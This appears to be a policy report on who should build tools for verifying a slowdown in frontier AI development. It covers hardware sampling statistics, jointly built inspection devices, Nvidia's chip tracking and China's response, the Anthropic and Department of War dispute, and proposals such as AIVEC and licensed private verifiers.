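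Publishing the enclosure's design might help an attacker. Aarne and Petrie answer a similar worry about factory security by arguing that the most dangerous attackers would be the states in the agreement, which would know the security arrangements anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep out independent reviewers. This argument is convincing for a treaty whose members all take part in the design, but less so for a device that a company buys from a single supplier, because most attackers wouldn't already know the design.

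### Watching the factory

Inspectors could also watch the chips being made. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, surveys possible attacks from chip design to the end of manufacturing and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where an attack would do the most harm. Because chipmakers guard their methods closely, neutral organisations would do the checking, with ways to share data without exposing trade secrets.

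Aarne and Petrie describe possible layers. Each group of states would have somebody at the factory, which would also have security cameras. Some machines would make only the approved design unless an international official authorised a change. A different organisation would test the finished chips, and customers would receive chips selected at random so that nobody could order a doctored batch.

If three checks each miss an altered batch 20% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. The protection is much weaker if the checks can fail for the same reason. For example, three laboratories that compare a chip with the same faulty blueprint will all approve it.

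### Opening devices at random

The most direct way to find altered hardware is to take some of it apart. This usually ruins the device, so inspectors can open only a sample. They have to choose the sample at random after the builder has delivered the whole batch, or the builder could make sure they get unaltered devices.

Suppose a builder delivers 200 devices, 10 of which contain a hidden feature, and inspectors open 30. The chance that a particular altered device stays closed is 170 in 200. If it does, 169 of the other 199 devices also stay closed, so the chance for the next altered device is 169 in 199, and so on. The chance of missing all 10 is:

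170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191 ≈ 0.19

The inspectors therefore have about an 81% chance of opening at least one altered device. The table shows the chance of missing every altered device in a batch of 200.

| Altered devices | 30 opened | 60 opened | 100 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 61% | 34% | 12% |
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 0.1% |

Sampling works well against a cheat who needs many altered devices, such as a country that wants to hide a large training run. Aarne and Petrie suggest opening about one device in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching somebody who had altered 1,000 devices, and a 95% chance with 3,000. But as Aarne and Petrie note, a thief may need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model. Inspectors would almost certainly miss it, so companies would need other protection against theft.

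These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered device when they open it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of missing all 10 in the first example rises from 19% to about 45%. Chips contain billions of tiny parts, so examining one properly requires expensive equipment and a reliable drawing to compare it with.

Sampling also finds only differences between devices, or between a device and its drawing. If the flaw is in the shared design, all 200 devices contain it and match the drawing, so the inspectors could open every one and find nothing wrong.

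### Sharing the construction

Rival states could guard against a flaw in the shared design by each supplying its own guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two processors, one from each side, that follow the same specification. The device passes on a result only if the two agree, so a false certificate would get through only if both processors gave the same false answer. Other countries could also trust the device as long as they didn't expect the two sides to collude.

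The drawback is that either side could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and accepting the majority result, so that a single faulty or rigged one can neither approve a false result nor block a true one. This requires more hardware, and in Aarne and Petrie's example, using two processors raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The processors also need separate designs, because three built from the same design would share its flaws.

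An auditor can use the same principle without changing the AI chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a network-based design that repeats the sampled computations on several different trusted systems. If one of those systems had a hidden feature that altered its results, they would disagree with the others.

The other option is for both sides to design and build one device together. Britain and Norway tried this with equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads. In 2007 their government laboratories began studying how an inspector could confirm that a sealed container held a warhead without learning how the warhead worked. Britain couldn't show the measurements to Norwegian inspectors, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it make them.

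The two teams together developed a device called an information barrier. A detector measures the gamma rays from the container, and a small computer compares them with criteria both sides have agreed on. The inspector sees only a green or a red light. The country that owns the warhead worries that the device might reveal more than this, while the inspecting country worries that the light might turn green for an empty box. Since both had worked on the design, each could check it for the flaw it feared. They tested an early version in Norway in 2009, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead. Norway played the nuclear-armed country and Britain the inspector.

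Joint construction doesn't remove the need for sampling, since one side could still swap a part after the design is finished. In arms control, the usual solution is to make extra units and let the inspectors pick at random which to use and which to take apart. They have to do this before the measurement, because a country is unlikely to release a device that has measured a real warhead and may have stored secrets. Pacing tools have the same problem. A company won't want to give a foreign laboratory a guarantee processor that has handled the company's training data. Inspectors would have to open unused devices and rely on seals and cameras to protect those already in data centres.

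The British and Norwegian example suits some pacing tools better than others. An information barrier checks one thing about a fixed type of object. A power meter or a one-way network connection is also simple enough that two teams could understand every part of it. A guarantee processor has to apply changing rules to changing AI methods, so the teams would have far more to check. Britain and Norway are also close allies with little reason to deceive each other. Their project shows that two governments can build an information barrier together, but it didn't test whether joint construction would stop a determined saboteur.

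### Does it still matter who builds the tool?

These checks remove much of the reason to keep governments from building simple tools such as power meters. Suppose a state altered 10 of 200 devices to steal a secret, and inspectors opened 30 at random before anyone used them. The state would have a 19% chance of getting the secret and an 81% chance of being discovered, so the attempt would be worthwhile only if the secret were worth more than about four times the loss from discovery. A government that expected such an inspection would have good reason not to tamper with the devices.

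The objection remains stronger when the weakness is in the design itself, because reviewers can find it only if they know what to look for, and an agency like the NSA may know of attacks that they don't. A government might also classify the design, which would rule out most of the checks. Checking also doesn't address the complaint that governments are slow, and building the tools jointly would probably slow the work further.

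The same methods can expose a private builder who adds a hidden feature at a government's request or leaves a gap for its own benefit. They don't show whether the rule being enforced is any good. If AI companies agreed on a limit so high that it wouldn't slow any of them down, an open device with perfect software could still enforce it. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep chip designs secret. A funder could make publication a condition of its grants, but that has little effect on a chipmaker that doesn't need the money.

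Few users could examine a chip or read a long proof themselves, so they would have to trust the people who do the checking. It would help if each side chose its own laboratory and all the laboratories published their methods. Those who sign software updates would need checking too, because a device that passed every inspection at delivery could gain a hidden feature a year later if all the signers approved new software that none of them had examined.

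How much the builder matters also depends on how soon the tool is needed. If governments need tools by 2028, they will have to rely mostly on meters, network taps and logging software. The builder's identity should matter least for these, because several groups could inspect and rebuild them fairly soon. For functions inside AI chips, users would still have to place a good deal of trust in the chip's designer and factory, whether or not a government paid for the work.

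## Would companies and other countries accept a tool that the US government built?

A pacing tool is useless if the people it monitors won't allow it in their data centres. Congress could order American companies to install a tool they dislike, but it has no authority over China. American companies and foreign governments therefore have different reasons to care who built the tool.

### What would companies fear?

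Companies worry about losing trade secrets, and about officials who might use a tool's findings to punish one company while sparing its rivals.

How much a company exposes depends on the access it gives auditors. An auditor who only asks questions and runs tests learns little about how the company trains its models, while one with an employee's access to its systems could learn a lot. METR has had this employee-level access at Anthropic, according to the AI Futures Project.

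Using government auditors creates an extra problem, because the government also buys AI models, brings antitrust cases and runs intelligence agencies. Officials might use the records a company hands over to prove it is slowing down in a contract negotiation or a prosecution. A law could forbid this, as US census law bars officials from using a person's answers for taxes or policing. But companies would still have to trust officials to obey such a law.

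The risk that a government will punish companies selectively depends more on the rule than on the tool used to enforce it. The AI Futures Project argues that a hostile government would find it hard to single out a company under a limit on compute, because the same percentage applies to every frontier company and auditors can count chip-hours. Officials could still take a bribe to overlook a violation, but the evidence would be fairly clear.

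A limit on risk would be easier to abuse. In one of the project's proposals, outside assessors estimate the chance that a company's work will cause an existential catastrophe, and the government requires each company to stay below, say, 1% a month. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's risk at 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.2%. The average is 0.9%, so the company may continue. If the government replaces the first assessor with one who says 1.5%, the average rises to 1.2% and the company has to stop. Nobody could prove the new assessor was biased, because nobody can observe the true risk. The project still considers a well-run version of this system the best option, because it would reward companies for making their work safer as well as for slowing it down.

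Compute limits aren't completely neutral either. A rule that 70% of compute must serve outside customers would barely affect a company that already sells most of its capacity, but a research company with few customers might have to leave many of its chips idle. An official who wanted to hurt the research company could propose a high percentage and apply it equally to everyone. Officials could also choose whom to audit first, or grant exceptions to companies they like.

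### The Department of War and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 shows how far the US government may go against a company that defies it. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) on terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

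Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared the company a supply-chain risk. The label is mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for spying or sabotage, and it can stop military contractors from using a company's products in work for his department.

The department argued that elected officials and military commanders should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto them. It also said it couldn't rely on a company that might restrict its product during a war. Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law didn't yet account for what AI can do. It sued in March, calling the designation illegal punishment for its views.

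On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures because she found they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

The department had a reasonable argument for changing suppliers, since any customer may stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes. Its attempt to keep other businesses from using Claude is more worrying for pacing, because it shows that officials may use a security power against an American company in a policy dispute. A rule that let officials judge whether a company's AI was too risky would give them another power they could use in this way.

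But the government did all this without having built any tool, so keeping its engineers away from a power meter would not have protected Anthropic. The company was protected mainly because the measures were public. It could challenge them in court, and it got a first ruling in about four weeks. If the department had been able to switch off Anthropic's chips remotely, the company could have lost its business before a judge read the case. Anthropic might not even have known there was anything to challenge if the department had slowed the chips through a hidden feature.

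The dispute didn't turn Anthropic's leaders against all government involvement, since Dario Amodei still signed the July statement five months later.

### Building a tool and ordering its use

Some of the others who signed in July were wary of what they were asking for. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI "into a few hands". He signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would probably be bad. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called himself "deeply wary" of how any government might use such powerful technology, but thought governments needed to understand what was coming. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

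Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected the request altogether. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, he argued that a global pacing body would act as a gatekeeper for AI, and that the United States would surrender control to it while China ignored its limits, leaving America more vulnerable. The newsletter partly agreed, warning that a government doesn't give power back once it has it, but said that only a government could organise the international coordination required.

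Drago and Thierer are mainly worried about who could order a slowdown, which is a separate matter from who builds the tools. Congress can require companies to use a tool that a private firm designed, just as it requires carmakers to install airbags. Barring government engineers from building the tools would therefore leave the government free to impose limits, fines and licences, but would make it harder for the government to add a secret function.

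The builder can still limit what a government can do with the tool by leaving functions out. A government can't order anyone to use an off-switch that doesn't exist, and adding one to the world's AI chips would take years. Someone who fears a gatekeeper should therefore care about what the tool can do, who controls its software updates, and whether the law includes an end date and a right of appeal. A government would have less control over AI if it built a power meter than if it held the keys to a privately built off-switch.

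Thierer's prediction about China also depends partly on the tools, since a working one would show whether China was ignoring the limits. But China would first have to accept the tool, and the closest thing so far to a test of whether it would is a dispute over Nvidia's chips.

### China questions Nvidia

In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, to keep smugglers from taking them to China. Its supporters said the technology already existed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In July 2025 the White House's AI strategy also proposed exploring location checks.

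Chinese officials treated these proposals as a security threat. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the Ministry of State Security published a warning on 21 July that some foreign chips might contain backdoors that let the manufacturer turn on a device's camera or microphone, or make the device collect data and send it back.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. According to Xinhua (2025), the Chinese state news agency, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely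 was mature. The regulator didn't name the experts or identify a particular backdoor. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported.

A summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the fine for ignoring a security flaw was at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal security review. Geopolitechs notes that the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in 2023. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products, and other Chinese companies became very cautious about buying them.

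Nvidia rejected the American proposals too. In August 2025, its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in kill switch would be a "gift to hackers" and would undermine trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper chip as a warning and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. But the company did not object to optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

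Nvidia's argument is strong against a secret off-switch, but weaker against a location report that the owner knows about and that can't stop the chip. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose both, since either could drive away Chinese customers.

### Nvidia starts tracking chips

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, later known as Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes it as opt-in and able to report power use and temperature and detect a chip's location. The software relies on data from the servers and on communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

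The delay before a chip replies to a message limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. In an optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets the reply 5 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

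A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can also cause delays. The check also fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine in Singapore and answers from there. It can't show whether a Chinese company is using the chip over the internet or whether the chip is training a model.

The chip industry kept opposing a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do it but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

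On 30 November Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips and that its records go into audits by the US Commerce Department. The software still isn't a kill switch, and customers know they are running it, but Nvidia took less than a year to make an optional product compulsory for some customers.

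### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress still has to vote on the final text, and the president has to sign it.

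The requirement may be less intrusive than Chinese officials feared. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including software, hardware and periodic inspections, so the department could leave the chips' circuits unchanged. It also gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman objects that operators could move smuggled chips before an inspection if they could predict its date.

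One of the other bills would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The backdoor dispute hasn't completely ended Nvidia's trade with China. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there last quarter, but it has stopped selling the H200, a stronger chip for which it had US licences.

A sales ban would also make functions built into American chips less useful for an agreement on pacing. The fewer American chips China buys, the more its data centres will rely on chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, which Nvidia's software can't monitor. A meter on the power cable avoids this problem because it works with any chip.

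### Why didn't a private builder escape suspicion?

China questioned Nvidia even though the company is private and had earned billions of dollars from Chinese customers, and no law yet required tracking. The regulator based its statement on what American lawmakers wanted Nvidia to do and what American experts said it could do. Nvidia's good intentions would not have resolved that concern, because a US law could override them.

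Nvidia also couldn't prove that its chips had no backdoors. Their design is a trade secret, so Chinese engineers could test a chip but not compare it with the full design. They would have had to rely on Nvidia's reputation, as customers of Crypto AG, another private company, had relied on its reputation.

American politicians don't trust Nvidia either. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the chief executive, Jensen Huang, of raising profits at the expense of national security. Being private didn't make Nvidia look neutral, since Chinese officials suspect that it would help Washington and these senators suspect that it has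 put sales to China ahead of American security.

Some of China's suspicion may have been tactical. The summons came during trade talks, and the state security ministry recommended Chinese chips for sensitive work in its warning, which also helps Chinese manufacturers. Many people in China had already become sceptical of the H20 after American officials said selling it could slow Huawei's growth. It's hard to tell how much of the dispute was about security.

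The case is also an imperfect test for pacing tools. The Chip Security Act is meant to keep advanced chips away from China, so the Chinese government had nothing to gain by accepting its methods. A pacing agreement would restrict American companies too, and China might accept some monitoring in exchange. But China would still have to allow in a foreign device that sends out reports, which its officials warned against in 2025.

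### What do Chinese officials and scientists want?

The clearest official advice comes from China's Ministry of State Security, which recommended Chinese chips and operating systems for key confidential positions, along with regular checks of device logs and unusual network traffic. An official who followed this advice could hardly allow an American-built network tap into an important data centre. But the ministry was discussing foreign technology in general, not a device that both countries had agreed on.

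On AI governance in general, the Chinese government prefers international bodies in which it has a strong voice. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. This indicates who China thinks should help set the rules, but not who it thinks should make the devices. Relations with the United States have also been tense. The AI Daily Brief reported that in July 2026 China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" over threatened sanctions on Chinese AI developers.

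Some leading Chinese scientists have called for joint work on verification. In September 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin issued a statement on AI safety with Western researchers in Venice. The group wanted governments, companies and philanthropists to fund independent research on verification methods, and wanted scientists from different countries to develop the methods and try to break them. They also hoped states could one day use these methods to check each other's claims. The Chinese scientists are influential in China, but they didn't speak for its government.

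China's treatment of encryption suggests how it might respond to an American tool for pacing AI. Chinese phones and web browsers routinely use the American standard AES. But China has its own cipher, SM4, for many official systems, and in 2025 it began its own search for quantum-resistant methods instead of adopting the American ones. It seems willing to let its citizens use an openly designed foreign standard, but not to rely on one to protect state secrets. It would probably treat frontier AI data centres like state secrets and be unwilling to rely on an American tool for them.

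### Could each side build its own tools?

If China measured its own data centres with Chinese tools and sent Washington the results, American officials would have little reason to believe them. Each country would have to install its tools in the other's data centres. The inspecting country could then trust the readings more, but the host would have a rival's equipment in its buildings.

It may be tolerable for the US and China to each use their own power meters. Both countries could attach a meter to the same cable, and neither meter would have access to the data being processed. Suppose the American meter in a Chinese data centre reads 50 megawatts and the Chinese one reads 44. If each should be accurate to within 2%, at least one is faulty or rigged. The readings don't show which, so the two sides would need to agree on a next step, such as testing both meters on a machine whose power use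 they know.

Separate tools are much less practical when a device must read confidential traffic. The host wouldn't want a rival's network tap, and the inspecting country wouldn't trust one the host built alone. The two sides could develop the tap together, as Britain and Norway did with their warhead detector, but engineers would need permission from both governments to share the work. Private researchers could start on a public design before that, as the Venice statement suggests, and let both countries examine it later.

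An international body could also own the tool. American national laboratories helped develop some of the equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to monitor nuclear material, and many countries accept it. The agency tests and approves the equipment before its inspectors use it, so those countries don't have to accept a device directly from the United States. But no AI agency has a comparable role, and many of the countries that accept nuclear inspections have a treaty obligation to do so.

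### Which builder could each party accept?

Acceptance depends on what information the tool can access and what it can do. The table shows the arrangement each party would be most likely to accept, judging by its interests and conduct so far.

| Party | Power meter | Tool that reads confidential records | Function that can stop chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI companies | Almost any builder, after independent tests | A private builder, with legal limits on how officials use the findings | Probably none voluntarily |
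| US government | Any builder, if its own specialists can test the device | A private or public builder that it can audit | One whose keys it holds or shares |
| China | Itself, or any builder whose device it can open and copy | A joint team | A joint team, with a Chinese veto over new rules |
| Countries that depend on American chips | Almost any builder | An international body or a builder they choose | An international body, if they have to accept one |

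The last group has the least bargaining power. A cloud company in Malaysia that needs Nvidia's chips would lose its supply if it refused Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia can therefore impose a tool on much of the world without a treaty, but it has much less power over China, which makes its own chips and whose government is willing to keep American ones out.

A tool built by the US government alone could work inside the United States because Congress can require companies to use it, although they would cooperate more readily with a builder they trusted. For an agreement with China, a tool built by an American company would be only slightly more acceptable to the Chinese than one built by the US government. Chinese engineers would need to inspect the design and help build the more intrusive parts, whichever American organisation started the work.

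## How could the work be divided between government, companies and non-profits?

Nearly all detailed plans divide the work between government and private organisations. They differ in which jobs they give to officials, from judging a prize contest to ordering a company to shut down its models. Of the plans compared here, only private auditing of AI companies had become law in any American state by December 2026. The plans for building new pacing tools were still proposals.

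### The AI Verification Consortium

The most detailed plan for building tools is AIVEC, the consortium that IFP proposed in August. CAISI and the AI industry would lead it together, and philanthropists would help pay for it. Its members would first decide which facts about AI computing they need to verify, and by when. They would then draw up a technical plan, give grants to the teams doing the work, and advise American diplomats on what could realistically be checked under an agreement.

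AI companies and cloud providers would donate servers to teams of researchers from companies, government and non-profits. The teams could tamper with these servers and even break them, which no company would want done to servers its customers depend on.

AIVEC would also offer prizes for well-defined problems. One problem is how to tell from a data centre's power use and chip temperatures whether it is training a model, even if the operator tries to disguise the work. Another is how to reduce the computing needed for zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else, but it takes far more computing than the answer itself. IFP cites ZPrize as a precedent, a set of industry-funded contests that paid out more than $4 million for faster cryptography of this kind. Average speeds rose 2.3- to 11.3-fold, with gains of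 up to 150-fold in one category. If a proof takes 10,000 times as much computing as the answer, an 11.3-fold improvement would still leave it needing nearly 900 times as much.

In the most ambitious prize, teams would compete to cheat on mock agreements and to catch each other cheating. AIVEC would ask companies and governments which agreements they might one day want, then invite teams to submit verification systems. Judges would look for weaknesses in the designs and choose the best. Each winning team would get a development budget and full control of a small cluster of AI chips. The teams would then sign mock agreements with each other and run real AI work. AIVEC would pay teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and teams that proved another team had broken one. Lucid Computing and others are already developing the idea.

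The clusters would each draw less than one megawatt. IFP cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, at least 4,000 times as much. A method that works in the contest could therefore fail in a frontier data centre.

AIVEC would next build a pilot data centre to test whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost. Its members would agree on a common design, and intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade the checks. IFP expects to need several pilots. It gives no price for them, but it cites estimates by the research organisation RAND for a different facility, a data centre that protects AI models from theft. RAND puts a small demonstration at $37 million to $50 million and a full-scale version at $277 million to $345 million. IFP wants to keep the two projects separate because some verification equipment,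 even if honestly built, would give spies and disloyal employees another way in.

Government engineers wouldn't have to design AIVEC's tools, which reduces the risk of their adding a hidden feature. But intelligence agencies would learn of weaknesses in the pilot and might keep some to themselves. The AI companies would have a conflict of interest too. They would help lead the consortium, supply its hardware, suggest the mock agreements and compete for the prizes, so they could steer the tests towards rules they already find easy to meet.

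CAISI would have a similar problem, because IFP suggests that it could judge the entries or appoint the judges, but also names it as a possible contestant. It would have to choose one role. IFP also says a non-profit could run the contest, which would solve the problem.

### AIVEC without the government

IFP says that philanthropists could set up AIVEC without the government, with one leader responsible for solving the whole problem. They could then pay for grants, simple prizes and a first set of servers without waiting for Congress to act or for CAISI to find a permanent director. IFP still prefers to include the government, mainly to bring the companies together and to say what a treaty would need.

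A private AIVEC would lose the intelligence agencies' help in attacking the pilot data centre. It would also need its own rules on donors, because the 2010 law on government prizes wouldn't cover a privately run contest. That law forbids agencies to give a private company special consideration in return for a donation. These drawbacks don't justify waiting, since CAISI could join later.

Foreign trust is harder to add later. IFP would ideally like other governments to join the research or at least observe it, but thinks starting quickly matters more. That seems right for a power meter, which foreign engineers can take apart once it exists. Starting without other governments is riskier for functions inside chips, because replacing a design that China rejects could take years.

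No government or donor appears to have funded AIVEC by early December.

### DARPA and the National Science Foundation

Besides AIVEC, IFP wants DARPA to fund prototypes and the NSF to fund basic research. DARPA's prototypes would let a company prove how it uses its chips without revealing trade secrets. The NSF could fund this research through agreements with industry or through X-Labs, its new programme for problems that university and company laboratories struggle to solve. Once a tool looked marketable, both agencies could support start-ups with small-business grants.

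These programmes would overlap with AIVEC but have different strengths. AIVEC would be better at using the companies' money and expertise, while DARPA knows more about national security and the NSF has links to scientists in many fields.

DARPA and the NSF would choose and fund the projects, while universities and companies would do most of the designing. Public money would make the researchers less dependent on AI companies. But DARPA, like the NSA, is part of the Pentagon, so a foreign government would have reason to suspect a prototype that DARPA paid for. The NSF is a civilian agency, and the researchers it funds normally publish their work, so it is a better source of money for anything that China might have to accept.

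The NSF could also start sooner, because its X-Labs money wouldn't need a new vote in Congress. But neither agency appears to have announced a verification programme yet.

### An agreement under the Defense Production Act

Samuel Hammond's plan would mainly let the companies act together. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, Hammond proposes an agreement in the style of section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. AI companies would share their safety and security practices and pay for a non-profit to check them. The non-profit would test models, collect incident reports, monitor the models that companies use internally, set standards and enforce an agreed procedure for slowing down.

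According to a Mercatus Center summary, Title VII of the act, which contains section 708, allows industries to make voluntary agreements that would normally break antitrust law. The president or a delegate must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Officials then invite the companies to meetings, which a government representative chairs and which must be transcribed in full. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the head of the FTC and find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

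A company that follows an approved agreement has a defence under both federal and state antitrust law, which FTC guidance can't provide. But the company can still be sued, and IFP found the same weakness in the bill on the copying of AI models. The company has to prove that the agreement covered what it did, and it loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

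The procedure can be fairly quick. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on an agreement for medical supplies on 21 May 2020 and published the agreement on 17 August. That agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, but for AI, officials would have to explain why national defence requires companies to produce less, which would be an unusual use of the section.

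In January 2024 the Biden administration used the act to collect information from AI developers. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule, but the government never finalised it, according to IFP. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) ranked the act among the most promising existing powers, but concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

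Hammond's plan can't start without a willing president, and the Trump administration has already dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. The companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about it, according to Law360. They may not need an exemption for everything, though. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes leave them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

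Under the plan, government engineers would not help build the tools, so the risk of a hidden feature is low. The companies' conflict of interest is a much greater risk, because they would fund the organisation that sets their standards and decides when they must slow down. Officials at the meetings could object to a weak rule, but they would see less of the non-profit's daily work. Hammond also leaves China for later, because he argues that the American companies have to solve their own collective action problem first.

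### Licensed private verifiers

Another way to divide the work is for the government to license private organisations to check AI companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed this idea, called "regulatory markets", with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets the required results, such as an acceptable level of risk, and AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking, and the government revokes the licence of any that lets its clients miss the required results.

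The non-profit Fathom promotes a voluntary version in *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate*, which proposes that a state or federal government set the goals and authorise "independent verification organizations" to write the technical criteria. AI companies could apply for a certificate, and a state could reward certified companies with some protection from lawsuits over harm. Fathom compares the verification organisations to Underwriters Laboratories, a company that has safety-tested consumer products since before the First World War. Fathom argues that expert organisations can update their criteria faster than a legislature can change a law.

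Companies that sell pacing tools or AI models have an interest in lenient verifiers. Fathom takes no corporate donations, but a verifier that depends on its clients' fees may hesitate to fail them. Suppose it has *n* clients who each pay the same fee, and one that deserves to fail will take its business elsewhere if it does. If the verifier passes that client anyway, there is a probability *r* that the government will find out and cancel its licence. The verifier keeps *n* − 1 fees if it fails the client and an average of *n*(1 − *r*) if it passes it, so passing it pays more whenever *r* is less than 1/*n*.

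A verifier with 20 clients would stay honest if the government caught more than 5% of its false certificates. If the verifier served only three frontier AI companies, the government would have to catch more than a third. The market for verifying frontier AI companies would be more prone to corruption than the market for testing toasters, because it would have so few clients.

Changing who hires verifiers can make their reports more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and other economists tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors re-measure some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment made these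 changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered most, but a licensing law for AI verifiers could include all of them.

Private checking has made the most legal progress of these plans. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports. Most of the law applies from January 2027, but the audit requirement starts later. Auditors must have suitable experience and get all the material they need, according to DLA Piper (2026).

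California followed on 9 September with two laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating verification organisations. The other requires a state agency to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors can't carry out the audits the laws cover. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed them because it feared separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing.

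Other states are further behind. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April, as Fathom announced, and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. A bill before the Minnesota Legislature would license verifiers. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license verifiers, and the FRONTIER Act also includes independent verification.

These laws don't create a way to verify a slowdown. California's laws cover assessments that a company needs to comply with state law, so they probably wouldn't apply to audits of a voluntary pacing agreement. California's register also may not open until after 2028, when the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated. But auditors who gain access to AI companies under these laws could later inspect records of compute use. The risk of hidden features also seems fairly low with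 private verifiers, provided that they use equipment others can examine.

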